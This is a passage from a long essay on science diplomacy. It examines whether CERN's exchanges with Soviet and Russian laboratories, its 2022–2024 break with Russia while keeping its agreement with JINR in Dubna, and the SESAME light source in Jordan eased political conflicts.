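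CERN's managers treated politics as a limit on their work. Their account is stronger evidence than a speech at an inauguration because they were writing for their own Council and had no reason to play down their influence. In the same period Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, who oversaw the exchange, wrote that cooperation with the East expressed a political desire, whereas cooperation with the United States hardly needed a formal decision because so many contacts already existed. The managers were now less interested in Soviet machines but still wanted to renew the exchange, partly to keep the laboratory's place in East–West relations after the Brezhnev–Nixon accord.

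CERN's Council had a draft protocol before it in late June 1975. The parties signed on 10 July, before the conference's final ceremony and while the diplomats were still finishing their text. Willibald Jentschke, one of CERN's two Directors-General, compared cooperation to vodka, a taste that becomes a habit once acquired. By July the managers evidently knew enough about where the conference was heading to go ahead.

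Scientific cooperation only partly followed East–West relations. CERN made new agreements when relations were improving, but it did not cancel them when relations got worse.

### The invasion of Czechoslovakia

Soviet-led troops entered Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, just over a year after CERN's agreement with Serpukhov. The invasion raised doubts in the West about continuing any exchanges with the Soviet Union. The World Federation of Scientific Workers, an international body of left-wing scientists' unions, had approached CERN about an event to commemorate Frédéric Joliot-Curie, but had to give it up because the Swiss government stopped issuing visas after the invasion.

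The main programme continued, and in April 1969 Léon Van Hove, CERN's leading theoretical physicist, told an American colleague that the Europeans were satisfied with their collaboration at Serpukhov. American talks with the Soviet side had stalled but resumed by February 1969 and led to the 1970 agreement. The invasion cannot explain why they stalled, because the meeting the Americans wanted by May 1968 had apparently already failed to take place.

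The scientific contact survived a crisis that might easily have ended it, but it is much harder to find any effect of that contact on politics. The Soviet government had signed agreements with France and CERN shortly before the invasion, and they did not prevent it.

CERN's internal rules help explain why the exchange lasted so long. *The Protest that Never Was* (Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, 2024) describes staff regulations that from 1955 discouraged political activity and required the Director-General's approval for it. After a revision in 1968, staff only had to give notice. The rules were meant partly to protect CERN's partnerships with laboratories in the United States and the Soviet Union, and managers applied them to campaigns of all kinds. In 1972 about 1,200 people at CERN signed an appeal asking their governments to press Washington to stop bombing Vietnam. The directors let it circulate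 inside the laboratory, but the Committee of Council, where the member states' representatives prepare the Council's business, kept it from reaching the governments. CERN's own publications did not mention it.

These rules kept Soviet and American physicists welcome during a war in which their governments backed opposite sides. They also kept the governments' quarrels out of official business, which made CERN a poor place to settle them.

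### The campaign for Yuri Orlov

The Helsinki accords soon led to a harder problem for CERN. The signatories had promised to respect human rights, and Yuri Orlov, a Soviet particle physicist, founded a group in Moscow to hold his government to that promise. The authorities arrested him in 1977 and, after what the CERN Courier calls a "political mock trial", sentenced him in 1978 to seven years in a labour camp.

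Foreign physicists protested at once. The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Protest Dissident's Arrest* reported a telegram from 220 European and American physicists to the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. At CERN, where several people knew Orlov personally, colleagues formed the Yuri Orlov Committee and sought support from politicians in the member states. Its founders included Georges Charpak, a later Nobel laureate who had also helped draft the Vietnam appeal.

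In the United States the protest turned into a partial boycott. More than 2,400 American scientists, 13 of them Nobel laureates, announced that they would severely restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union to protest the imprisonment of Orlov and of Anatoly Shcharansky, another human rights campaigner, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*. They included 18 past or present directors of major laboratories, the sort of people exchanges depended on.

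Even sympathisers disagreed about how far to take their protest. *Orlov trial in perspective*, a 1978 editorial in Physics Today, welcomed American and West European scientists' decisions to cancel trips to Soviet conferences and laboratories. But it argued that the trial should not end the arms talks or official scientific relations. On this view, individuals could stay away in protest while institutions kept their agreements.

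CERN's governing bodies followed roughly the same course, but less openly. In 1978 and 1981 the Committee of Council discussed whether human rights in the Soviet Union should affect the exchange, but only outside its official meetings, and it kept the question off the Council's agenda. By 1982 the campaign seriously threatened the programme, but that December the committee recommended continuing it, and the Council agreed in June 1983. From that year the exchange also included the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, nuclear physics institutes in Leningrad and Novosibirsk, and two Moscow universities.

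### Why the exchange grew in 1983

The Council's decision went against the political trend. Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan since December 1979, and Swissinfo's *Geneva remembers turning point in Cold War* (2005) describes relations in this period as the worst for many years. In the autumn after the decision, the United States deployed medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva arms talks. When a conference on confidence-building measures opened in January 1984, it was the only arms control forum still working, according to the historical study *Overcoming the Second Cold War*.

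The dates of the agreements fit the building of accelerators at least as well as they fit political thaws. The agreements of 1959, 1967, 1970 and 1975 all came when a new machine had just taken the energy record or was nearing completion. Renewal in 1982 would be surprising if the agreements depended on thaws, but the attraction that year was the planned accelerating and storage complex at Serpukhov, known as UNK. Hof, Ienna and Turchetti link the committee's recommendation to access to UNK.

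Up to 1975 it is hard to tell whether thaws or new machines drove the cooperation, because each important new machine arrived during a thaw. The decision of 1982–83 separates the two explanations, because the exchange continued when relations were bad but a machine was in prospect. This is only one case, and inertia helped, since extending an agreement takes less political will than starting one. A reasonable reading is that a thaw was needed to begin this kind of cooperation, while an attractive machine was often enough to keep it going.

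### The dinner at CERN in 1985

Herwig Schopper, a German physicist who was CERN's Director-General from 1981 to 1988, credited the laboratory with helping to end a 1985 impasse in disarmament negotiations in Geneva. He recalled in the CERN Courier that one of the negotiators asked him to invite the key experts to CERN, as neutral territory, and that "at a confidential dinner the knot was untied". He concluded that trust built in scientific cooperation can affect politics.

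If this happened as Schopper tells it, it is the only known occasion in the period when a physics laboratory directly helped the superpowers to negotiate. But the story appears to rest on his word alone. In his account, he names neither the negotiator nor the guests and does not say what the impasse was about, so others have little to check.

The setting is plausible, because American and Soviet teams were negotiating in Geneva that year. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Negotiators Resume Talks* (1985) reported the opening of their third round in September. The chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, refused to discuss it, citing a confidentiality agreement. Newspapers would therefore probably have missed a private dinner, so the lack of coverage does not count against Schopper's account. But he had a clear motive to think well of the evening. He believed in "science for peace" all his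 life, and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week* (2022) records him telling a group visiting CERN that year that it meant the same to him as science diplomacy.

Even if Schopper remembered correctly, the experts were already in Geneva, in a neutral country, and meeting each other. CERN gave them a discreet place to eat, which may have been useful, but it did not create contact between governments that had none. Schopper does not say that the guests were physicists or that any of them had worked at CERN, so his remark about trust from scientific cooperation goes further than his story. The negotiations produced no treaty until December 1987. A delegation's report on the dinner or a guest's memoir would make the account much more valuable.

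The Geneva summit of November 1985 is better documented, and there governments took the initiative. The United States asked Edouard Brunner, a senior Swiss diplomat, to organise it. Reagan and Gorbachev proposed an international fusion energy project there, which became the ITER reactor now under construction in France. ITER describes the proposal as a powerful symbol of the world the two leaders wanted to shape. They had already decided to talk, and a shared scientific project was a good way to show it.

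### China leaves Dubna

The superpowers never shared ownership of a laboratory, but the Soviet Union and China did, as the two largest contributors to JINR. This did not prevent their split over ideology, nuclear weapons and the leadership of the communist world. Moscow withdrew its technical advisers from China in 1960, China left the institute in 1965, and Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on their common border in 1969.

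China's membership outlasted its first open break with Moscow by about five years, which is some evidence that shared science builds trust. But a membership list is weak evidence of daily cooperation, and the quarrel grew steadily worse during those years. Among other things, Beijing objected to Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence with the West, the same policy that had brought CERN's physicists to Dubna. In the early 1960s, the institute was therefore gaining visitors from the rival bloc while losing its second-largest contributor.

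China's departure from Dubna is a harder test of the claim that shared science improves relations than anything in the exchange with CERN. China and the Soviet Union shared a budget and a governing body there, and both were officially committed to socialist brotherhood. If a shared laboratory could hold two states together by itself, Dubna should have had a good chance of doing so.

### The world accelerator

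Physicists' most ambitious plan was a single accelerator that all the major powers would build and run together. Robert Wilson, who later became the first director of Fermilab, took up the idea in 1960. A CERN physicist who visited the United States in those years thought politics was a bigger obstacle than money, writing that "the main breakthrough required is political".

Détente seemed to bring that breakthrough closer. In September 1971, 45 physicists, 15 each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe, met at Morges, near Geneva, and agreed to set up a joint study group on the future of the field. The 1973 accord between Brezhnev and Nixon mentioned jointly designed and built facilities. Early in 1974 Wilson wrote to Jentschke under the heading "An International Physics Laboratory Now". He proposed merging CERN, IHEP and his own laboratory into a World Physics Institute with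 three branches under one "super-council", and he expected political and social benefits as well as better physics. His plan left out the smaller laboratories and had no site outside the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union.

The merger never produced a jointly run machine. Hof and colleagues endorse an earlier explanation by the historians Adrienne Kolb and Lillian Hoddeson, that physicists wanted higher energies while governments wanted geopolitical advantage. The American part of the effort eventually became the Superconducting Super Collider, a national project that the United States abandoned before it was finished.

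Wilson's plan failed at the most favourable moment of the Cold War, when the leaders of both superpowers were on record in favour of joint facilities. The exchanges that succeeded required much less of governments, because each side kept its own machine and could stop admitting visitors whenever it liked. Under Wilson's plan, they would have had to give part of that control to a council that included their main rival, and friendly relations between laboratory directors were not enough to persuade them.

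### What the period supports

The contact claim fits CERN and the Soviet laboratories well. Their exchange began within weeks of the U-2 incident and survived the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Orlov campaign and the missile crisis of the early 1980s. The claim fits other cases less well. American exchanges were more easily interrupted, and China's membership of JINR ended in the first serious quarrel. CERN had advantages that other laboratories lacked, including a neutral host country and managers who kept political disputes off the agenda.

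There is decent evidence that individuals came to like and trust one another. Liberman remembers lasting friendships from his winter at Serpukhov, and some participants met again a few years later in Illinois to repeat the experiment. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who advised on its relations with non-member states, writes in *Science knows no boundaries* (2002) that thousands of students attended the schools that CERN and JINR ran jointly from the 1960s, and that friendships formed there grew into collaborations. Both men were insiders. The Orlov committee is more convincing evidence because its members were willing to risk a valuable exchange for a colleague. But their loyalty to Orlov set them against his government, so in this case personal trust made official cooperation harder.

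Leaving aside scientists who met specifically to discuss weapons, at Pugwash and elsewhere, the only evidence that physics gave East and West a channel for communication is Schopper's account of the dinner. That account is unconfirmed and would prove little even if confirmed.

The claim that shared physics improved East–West relations has the least support. Except perhaps in 1970, the main agreements followed political openings, and CERN's managers said in private that they were waiting for one. The laboratories did not prevent the Sino-Soviet split, and détente broke down while the exchanges continued. Ellis argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that CERN and JINR could take advantage of the fall of the Berlin Wall because they had stayed in touch. In 1992 the two signed a cooperation agreement that covered JINR's part in building the Large Hadron Collider, according to the CERN Courier's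 *CERN and JINR sign new agreement* (2010). Their earlier contacts probably made that agreement easier, but the political change that allowed it came from elsewhere.

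## Why did CERN end cooperation with Russia and keep its agreement with Dubna?

More Russian physicists were working with CERN just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 than ever before. Between 1968 and 1975, about 50 Soviet scientists a year went to Geneva. By early 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia, several hundred of them from JINR, were working on CERN's programme, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). Russia was also an observer at CERN's Council, so its officials could attend sessions but not vote.

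The annexation of Crimea in March 2014 had not interrupted this cooperation. That December the Council welcomed JINR as an observer too, and CERN became an observer at Dubna in return, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015). In April 2019 Russia and CERN signed a broader agreement in Geneva. Grigory Trubnikov, who led the Russian delegation as first deputy minister of science and is now JINR's director, called it a historic moment, the local outlet Dubnapress reported in *Особый документ «индивидуального кроя»*.

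Within three years of the invasion of Ukraine, CERN had cut its ties with Russia's national institutes but kept a restricted agreement with JINR in Dubna. It cut those ties because its member governments opposed the war. The JINR agreement survived at least as much because of a voting rule as because of those governments' views.

### The Council's decisions

On 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, the CERN Council met in an extraordinary session. It condemned the invasion, suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations with Russian institutions until further notice, but allowed existing work to continue (CERN, 2022). Euronews (2022) overstated the decision, reporting that the member states had decided to end all collaboration. It also reported that they had acted at the request of Ukrainian scientists. Ukraine had been an associate member of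 CERN, a status below full membership, since 2016.

CERN's member states ended cooperation with Russia on their own judgement, although some accounts describe the break as compliance with UN sanctions. The UN has imposed no sanctions on Russia over the invasion, because Russia can veto them in the Security Council. CERN's Council instead cited a General Assembly resolution deploring the aggression. All 23 member states had voted for that resolution, so they knew they agreed, but it did not oblige any laboratory to act. CERN's own text mentions sanctions only once, in a line committing the management to comply with any that applied.

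The Council's measures of 25 March had more effect on daily work. The Council condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion and endorsed the management's suspension of exchanges of money, materials and staff. It also withdrew CERN's scientists from Russian scientific committees, stopped joint events and halted new contracts of association, which visiting scientists need to work at CERN. Newcomers from Russian institutes could no longer join, so the number of participants could only fall. The Council imposed much the same restrictions on JINR and suspended its observer status.

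At that session the Council also considered suspending the cooperation agreements, but first asked for an action plan and an analysis of the consequences. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) explains that the 2019 agreement with Russia ran for five years and then renewed automatically for another five unless one side gave written notice at least six months ahead. On 16 June 2022, instead of suspending the agreement, the Council declared that it intended to end it when the five years were up, but left itself free to reconsider if the situation in Ukraine changed. It took the same position on CERN's agreement with Belarus, whose government had let Russian forces invade Ukraine from its territory. The delay gave the experiments more than two years to replace Russian people and parts, and Moscow the same time to end the war.

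The Council made the final decision on 15 December 2023. According to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023), the agreement with Belarus would end on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. The Council also ended the separate memoranda under which Russian and Belarusian institutes took part in individual experiments. CERN (2023) announced that it would continue relations with scientists of Russian or Belarusian nationality who were affiliated with other institutions.

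CERN let the agreements lapse, but this required a decision because they would otherwise have renewed automatically. The June 2022 resolution on Russia had needed votes from two-thirds of all member states, or 16 of 23. The Council does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, a republished investigation by the outlet T-invariant, cites a report in The Geneva Observer that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained on the final decision. If that is correct, at most 17 states voted for the break, and if the same two-thirds rule applied, two more abstentions would have defeated it. Eliezer Rabinovici, one of the founders of SESAME, was president of the Council at the time.

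The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). After the agreement expired, the ministry published a notice of its termination. TASS's *Russia-CERN cooperation agreement terminated on December 1* reported the notice and mentioned no Russian countermeasure.

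### What the break cost

Published figures for the number of people affected range from about 1,000 to fewer than 350 because they cover different groups at different times. The figure of about 1,000 includes everyone from an institute in Russia before the invasion, including the JINR staff whom CERN later exempted. In mid-2024 Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* put the number of researchers affected by the end of the Russian and Belarusian agreements at more than 400. Swissinfo's *CERN ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* reported that by late November fewer than 350 scientists still had a Russian affiliation, and that most of them did not live in Geneva. This last figure understates the loss because CERN had admitted no new people from Russian institutes for more than two and a half years, and some of those already there had changed employers.

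Russian scientists who had settled near Geneva faced the most immediate problem, because they would lose their visas without a link to CERN. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that the laboratory had identified a few dozen scientists who could not or did not want to return to Russia. Some had signed statements against their government, which made returning dangerous. CERN also gave priority to people who would be hard to replace on the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 found affiliations in Europe or the United States and could stay, while a much smaller number were still looking when the agreement expired.

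The help that colleagues gave these Russian physicists supports the claim that working together built personal trust. Meduza reports that hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN signed an open letter against the invasion, and the Council's March 2022 resolution referred to many Russians with whom CERN had "trustfully cooperated". Signing such a letter was risky, and finding someone a job takes more effort than calling him a friend. But these Russians and their colleagues agreed about the war, so their example is little evidence of trust between physicists who disagreed about it.

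About 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN let them keep access to its data for a year so they could finish their theses, and Mnich said the laboratory would see whether it could extend this. Students who had not yet started lost more, because the ban on new contracts had already shut them out in March 2022. One Russian scientist told T-invariant that he and others had spent two years asking CERN's management to admit young people, without success. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna who works at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, expects such students to look to China and other Asian countries, or to put their skills to military use in Russia. Nobody has published figures on how many have done either.

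The financial cost to CERN was modest. Russia had been due to pay 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards maintaining and operating the experiments, about 0.2 per cent of the member states' annual contributions. It had also promised equipment worth 50 million francs, spread over several years, for upgrades to the accelerator and the detectors. CERN and its partners have to cover both. Replacing Russian expertise was probably harder. Teams on ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors, spent months transferring tasks and know-how from Russian groups to others. Mnich thought this had succeeded in most cases, though he allowed that in some "science will suffer".

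Earlier Russian contributions are still in use. The CMS detector, ATLAS's counterpart, contains brass from more than a million shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stored since the Second World War. Metalworkers melted down the casings and machined the brass into detector parts, which reached CERN in 2002 and 2003.

The physicists also disagreed over how to credit Russian work. Papers from the large experiments normally list every member of the collaboration and their institute, which would have put Ukrainian institutes beside Russian ones that had endorsed the war. In spring 2023, before the Council's final vote, the experimental teams decided to leave Russian institutes out of their author lists but still credit the physicists who worked there. Scientists who went back to Russian institutes after November 2024 remain on publications for a year, like anyone else who leaves a collaboration.

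### Why the agreement with Dubna survived

JINR had a separate agreement with CERN, dating from 2010 and due to renew automatically in January 2025. On 16 June 2022, the Council announced that it meant to end the agreement with Russia but promised only to review the one with JINR. In a separate resolution on JINR, the Council set out the points later argued on each side, that JINR was an intergovernmental organisation with a long record of collaboration, and that it had close ties to the Russian government, which provided most of its money.

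The review ended in June 2024. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records that the Council decided not to terminate the agreement at its expiry on 27 January 2025. But according to T-invariant's unnamed sources, 13 of the 23 member states had voted to end it, a majority but less than the required two-thirds. Swissinfo reported that many countries had abstained and that only Hungary had clearly opposed the exclusion. Thirteen votes to one would have been enough if abstentions had not counted, so the motion must have needed two-thirds of all the members, or 16 votes, and fallen three short.

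T-invariant's sources also said that an earlier attempt had failed in March, when Germany's abstention was decisive. If these accounts are right, JINR kept its agreement even though most member states wanted to end it. If each renewal had instead required approval from two-thirds of the members, JINR would have lost the agreement.

The members that abstained did not have to explain their decision publicly, so the published case for the exception comes mainly from CERN's staff and from individual scientists. Arnaud Marsollier, CERN's spokesperson, said that JINR was organised internationally, much like CERN, and that relations with it were now only symbolic. After the vote, Fabiola Gianotti, the Director-General, noted that CERN had collaborated with the institute since 1957. László Lengyel, Hungary's delegate, denied that his vote was political and said he only wanted to continue a research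 collaboration that worked well. Others wanted to maintain contact, including Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist who works on CMS, who called the agreement a "channel of communication and collaboration".

Expelling JINR would also have punished countries that had not invaded Ukraine. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan strengthens cooperation with Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (2026), Kazakhstan, for example, has 84 specialists there, the second-largest national group. But the fact that a group of 84 ranks second shows how far Russia predominates.

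Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS who works for France's national research agency, has made the most detailed case against CERN's exception for JINR. According to her figures from public records, Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees. The Soviet Union paid 47 per cent of the budget when the institute began in 1956. Hryn'ova also found that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes that the United States, the European Union, Japan or others have sanctioned for acquiring, or trying to acquire, supplies for the Russian military.

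Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on CERN's Council and was its representative at Dubna for more than twenty years, objects that some of the research at Dubna has military as well as civilian uses. He also told The Times that the agreement gave Russian spies a back door to the latest advances in science. The spying argument is weak for particle physics, whose results CERN publishes, and somewhat stronger for detector electronics and accelerator technology. 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие* (2026), a Russian news report on the institute's 70th anniversary, supports his point about dual use. In it, a JINR physicist explains that the institute's new accelerator complex, NICA, also irradiates electronic components to test whether they will survive in spacecraft. Military satellites need such components as much as civilian ones do.

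On 13 June 2024, a week before the vote, Vladimir Putin visited Dubna. According to Swissinfo, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, was also there, and Putin said afterwards that joint efforts by science and industry were crucial to the country's security. At another meeting during the visit, he told scientists that Russia was open to cooperation. Hryn'ova emailed colleagues across CERN with quotations from the Kremlin's website and argued that the visit showed JINR was serving Russia's military industry. The email seems not to have changed enough votes to end the agreement with JINR.

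The exception for JINR is narrow. Mnich (2024) said in *Report from CERN*, a talk to European physicists two weeks after the vote, that JINR and its staff could remain members of current experiments, but every restriction of March 2022 stayed in force. JINR therefore cannot start new projects or hold joint events with CERN, neither organisation sits on the other's committees, and only scientists already involved with CERN can take part. Glazov, who attended a joint CERN–JINR school as a student and found it inspiring, thinks young physicists lose most from these limits.

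The Russian authorities further narrowed the loophole that let Russian scientists stay at CERN through a JINR affiliation. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a Putin ally who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, forbade his employees to use it. Several scientists confirmed the ban to T-invariant, and Kovalchuk himself called such affiliations a Western scheme to exploit Russian scientists. The Ukrainian delegates also opposed the loophole, but for opposite reasons.

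### JINR's position since the vote

In a September 2024 resolution, JINR's Scientific Council welcomed CERN's decision and thanked the Russian government for its support. JINR later reported that CERN made the decision in September and extended the agreement by five years. The vote was in June according to CERN's records, but the five years match the agreement's terms. If nothing changes, the agreement will next renew automatically in January 2030, and CERN would have to give notice by July 2029 to prevent that. JINR counted 180 of its employees working on CERN's programme.

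As of October 2026, CERN does not appear to have changed its position. Its help page for visiting scientists, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, still states that JINR's participation continues and that the restrictions of March 2022 remain. Neither *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Second Session of the Council* (CERN, June 2025) nor *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (CERN, June 2026) lists a decision on Russia or JINR. The Council has meanwhile moved closer to Ukraine. In December 2025 it voted to join an international coalition that supports Ukrainian science (CERN, *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council*, 2025), and in March 2026 CERN adopted a resolution on Ukraine's financial contribution for the year (CERN, 2026).

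JINR still operates, with fifteen member states, down from eighteen in 1992. Eight more countries are associates or partners. In March 2026 the member governments set up a working group on revising the institute's charter (JINR, 2026). A revision could change how the institute divides control.

### The dispute over the break

In spring 2022 Jung and other scientists founded the Science4Peace Forum to promote peace through science. They argue that CERN exists partly to keep people working together across borders, so cutting ties with Russia contradicts its purpose when it matters most. In *The CERN decision to end cooperation* (2022), the World Federation of Scientific Workers agreed, warning that both sides would suffer and citing its record of keeping scientists in contact during the Cold War.

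The federation also accused CERN of double standards. Israel has a full seat on the Council, and in 2022 an Israeli, Rabinovici, was its president, despite what the federation called a decades-old aggressive policy towards the Palestinians. This is a fair challenge to the principle the Council stated in 2022, that aggression by one country against another runs against CERN's values. The Council's practical reason for acting against Russia was narrower. All its member states, including Israel, had just voted the same way at the UN about this war, and they have never been so united about Israel. That explains the decision, but the principle still looks selective.

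Some critics feared that the break would help the Russian government, and Kovalchuk's comments support this view. He called the return of Russian specialists from CERN "basically a gift", and told Putin in September 2024 that it would lead to a technological breakthrough. But Kovalchuk had reason to present a loss as a gain, and there is little sign that many specialists returned. Most of the scientists still listed at CERN at the end did not live in Geneva, and about 90 others had found jobs abroad. His remarks are better evidence that officials who wanted Russian science to be self-sufficient welcomed the break than that Russia benefited from it.

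Supporters of the break object to the institutes rather than to individual scientists. Russian research organisations had publicly endorsed the war, and a cooperation agreement gives them money, equipment and prestige. Hryn'ova says the discussion at CERN was about whether to work with institutes "while they support the war" and carry out military projects. On this view, exchanging physicists cannot be neutral when one side's laboratories have joined the war effort.

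Gerson Sher's support for the break carries some weight because he spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, many of those years at the US National Science Foundation. He told Physics Today that he believes passionately in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy, but that Ukraine is not the Cold War: "It's a hot war." He expects relations to resume when the fighting ends, and thinks JINR should also face a boycott if its scientists are discussing with Putin how to help the war effort.

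The distinction between hot and cold war does not fully explain what CERN did, though. Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for more than three years when CERN's Council extended the Soviet exchange in June 1983. The United States was at war in Vietnam when the first CERN teams went to Serpukhov, and CERN did not loosen its ties with American laboratories because of the war. Those wars were in Asia, whereas in 2022 Russia was attacking a European country that belonged to CERN.

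### Why contact survived 1968 but not 2022

CERN faced different conditions in 2022 than after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Czechoslovakia belonged to JINR but not to CERN, so nobody represented it on CERN's Council. In 2022 Ukraine had a delegate there and physicists in many of the experiments. The two invasions also differed in scale. The Czechoslovak army did not resist, and the crisis was fading from European politics within a year, whereas the war in Ukraine had lasted nearly two years, with no sign of ending, when the Council took its final vote.

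CERN also had much less to lose in 2022 than in 1968. In 1968 the Soviet Union had the most powerful accelerator in the world, and Western European physicists had shipped their equipment to it a month before Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia. By 2022 the best machine was CERN's own, and Russia was one of many contributors to it. CERN could replace the Russian share for a few million francs a year and some hurried training. The Russians had far more to lose, but they had no vote. Cold War exchanges had survived bad relations when CERN's physicists wanted something that only the other side could provide, and in 2022 they wanted nothing of that kind from Russia.

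CERN's governing bodies also treated politics differently in 2022. In the 1970s and early 1980s they had kept the Vietnam appeal and the Orlov case out of the Council's official business, but within two weeks of the invasion the Council called a special session about it. That would have been difficult to avoid, since Russian institutes had taken a public position on the war and most member governments were imposing sanctions that made it hard to move money, goods or people to Russia. Those restrictions caused many collaborations elsewhere to dwindle without any formal decision.

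The contact claim therefore fails for CERN and Russia's national institutes, though contact ended more gradually than a list of agreements would suggest. Physicists who already had contracts could keep working at CERN for two years and nine months while their country was at war with another participant's. Contact had expanded after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when Western sanctions were milder and the fighting was more limited. A shared laboratory can apparently keep rivals working together through a crisis that its member governments will tolerate, but CERN could not do so once nearly all of them had decided to isolate Russia.

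JINR is a partial exception, more because of the rules of its agreement than because of any success in easing the conflict. It is an international organisation with its own treaty, its agreement with CERN renewed automatically, and opponents could not assemble the majority needed to end the agreement. As a result, about 180 people kept their contact, but no newcomers may join them, so the group shrinks whenever one of them retires or changes jobs.

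## How has SESAME kept hostile states in one organisation?

Russia was only a guest at CERN, whereas the rival states in SESAME own their laboratory together. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus, as The Jerusalem Post's *Science for peace* noted around the time the laboratory opened. All five were still members in July 2026, although Israel and Iran had fought two wars by then and Iran was firing missiles at American forces in Jordan, which hosts the laboratory.

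### A German machine for a Middle Eastern idea

The project began among theoretical physicists at CERN. In 1993, shortly after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords, the Italian physicist Sergio Fubini told Eliezer Rabinovici, an Israeli colleague, that it was time to test "your idealism" about joint Arab–Israeli research. They formed a committee, which the Pakistani Nobel laureate Abdus Salam joined, and went to Cairo to see Egypt's minister for higher education. Rabinovici recalls hearing there that President Hosni Mubarak had decided to take politics out of scientific work with Israel.

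In November 1995 about 100 scientists met in a Bedouin tent at Dahab, in Sinai. An Israeli extremist had murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin a few weeks earlier, and at the Egyptian minister's request everyone stood in silence for him. No second meeting followed. "But then the buses began to explode," Rabinovici recalled in Scientific American's *Particles for Peace*, and the committee retreated to Turin. The project had started during a political thaw, as the Cold War exchanges had, and it nearly ended when relations worsened again.

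In Turin in November 1996, the German physicist Gus Voss revived the project by suggesting, also on behalf of Herman Winick of the American accelerator laboratory SLAC, that a Berlin light source called BESSY I be moved to the Middle East. BESSY I was about to close, and the German government agreed to give it away if somebody else paid for dismantling and transport. A light source suited the region because biologists, chemists and archaeologists could all use it, which gave the project a chance of finding enough users. The project's founders knew that a rebuilt old machine would not attract first-class scientists, but they could build an organisation around it. In 2004 they dropped the plan to rebuild BESSY I and chose a new, more powerful ring, using the German parts to supply it with electrons.

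At a meeting in Paris in 1999 the founders set up an interim council under Herwig Schopper, the former CERN Director-General. In April 2000, at CERN, the council chose Jordan over five other countries in the region to host the laboratory. Schopper still needed a commitment from the Jordanian government and could not get a meeting at the right level. He telephoned a former student, Isa Khubeis, by then vice-president of a Jordanian university, and at dinner in Khubeis's house he met a government minister, Khaled Toukan, and a prince. The next day he saw the king and left with a written agreement. *SESAME: A Beacon of Light in the Middle East* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025) gives this account from inside the project, since Rolf Heuer is president of SESAME's Council. Schopper's personal contacts gave him access to a government, but that government was on speaking terms with every country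 involved.

Jordan provided the land and paid for the building, and King Abdullah II attended the groundbreaking in January 2003. SESAME formally came into existence in April 2004, once enough states had joined.

### How states that do not recognise each other can share a council

Several of the governments had no relations with one another, which made an ordinary treaty between them difficult. Schopper borrowed a solution from CERN's founding. UNESCO acted as depositary, the body that keeps the statutes and receives each state's notice that it is joining. The notice was signed by the head of state or someone acting with the head of state's authority. Iran could therefore join an organisation to which Israel belonged without communicating with Israel.

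The members, not UNESCO, have full control of the laboratory's development, use and finances, according to EUbusiness, a news site on European affairs. Their delegates meet in a Council, under statutes that the founders largely copied from CERN's. The Council does not require members to admit talking to each other, so a government can take part while denying that it has any dealings with its enemy. In 2010 Javad Rahighi, an Iranian nuclear researcher involved in the project, insisted that his delegation had never met the Israelis directly: "They are present in the same room, but there are no direct meetings." Ynet's *Iranian physicist acquainted with Israeli scientists* also quoted Rabinovici, who remembered speaking to one of the Iranians at an informal meeting.

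Outsiders hold some of the positions that members might otherwise fight over. All three Council presidents have been European physicists who had previously run CERN: Schopper, Chris Llewellyn Smith from 2008, and Heuer from 2017. Seventeen countries, including the United States, China and Russia, are observers, as are CERN and the European Union. But the director, Toukan, comes from a member state, Jordan. Rabinovici writes that Israel had asked for a Palestinian director, but that this did not happen, for reasons "none of which depended on Israel".

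Another set of outsiders decides who may use the machine. A scientist submits a proposal, and one of four panels of international experts judges it alongside others in the same field. According to Lausi and colleagues, between 50 and 60 per cent of proposals succeed. An Iranian chemist who wants beamtime does not need an Israeli delegate's approval, and any rejection comes from specialists. The newest instrument is a partial exception. A Turkish consortium paid for it, and Turkish users have a reserved share of its time.

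Jordan's main qualification as host was that it had diplomatic relations with every other member. This mattered because scientists could have trouble attending meetings in other member states. Physics Today's *Progress and problems with Middle East light source* reports that a group of Iranians failed to get visas for a users' meeting in Egypt.

### Who paid for the ring

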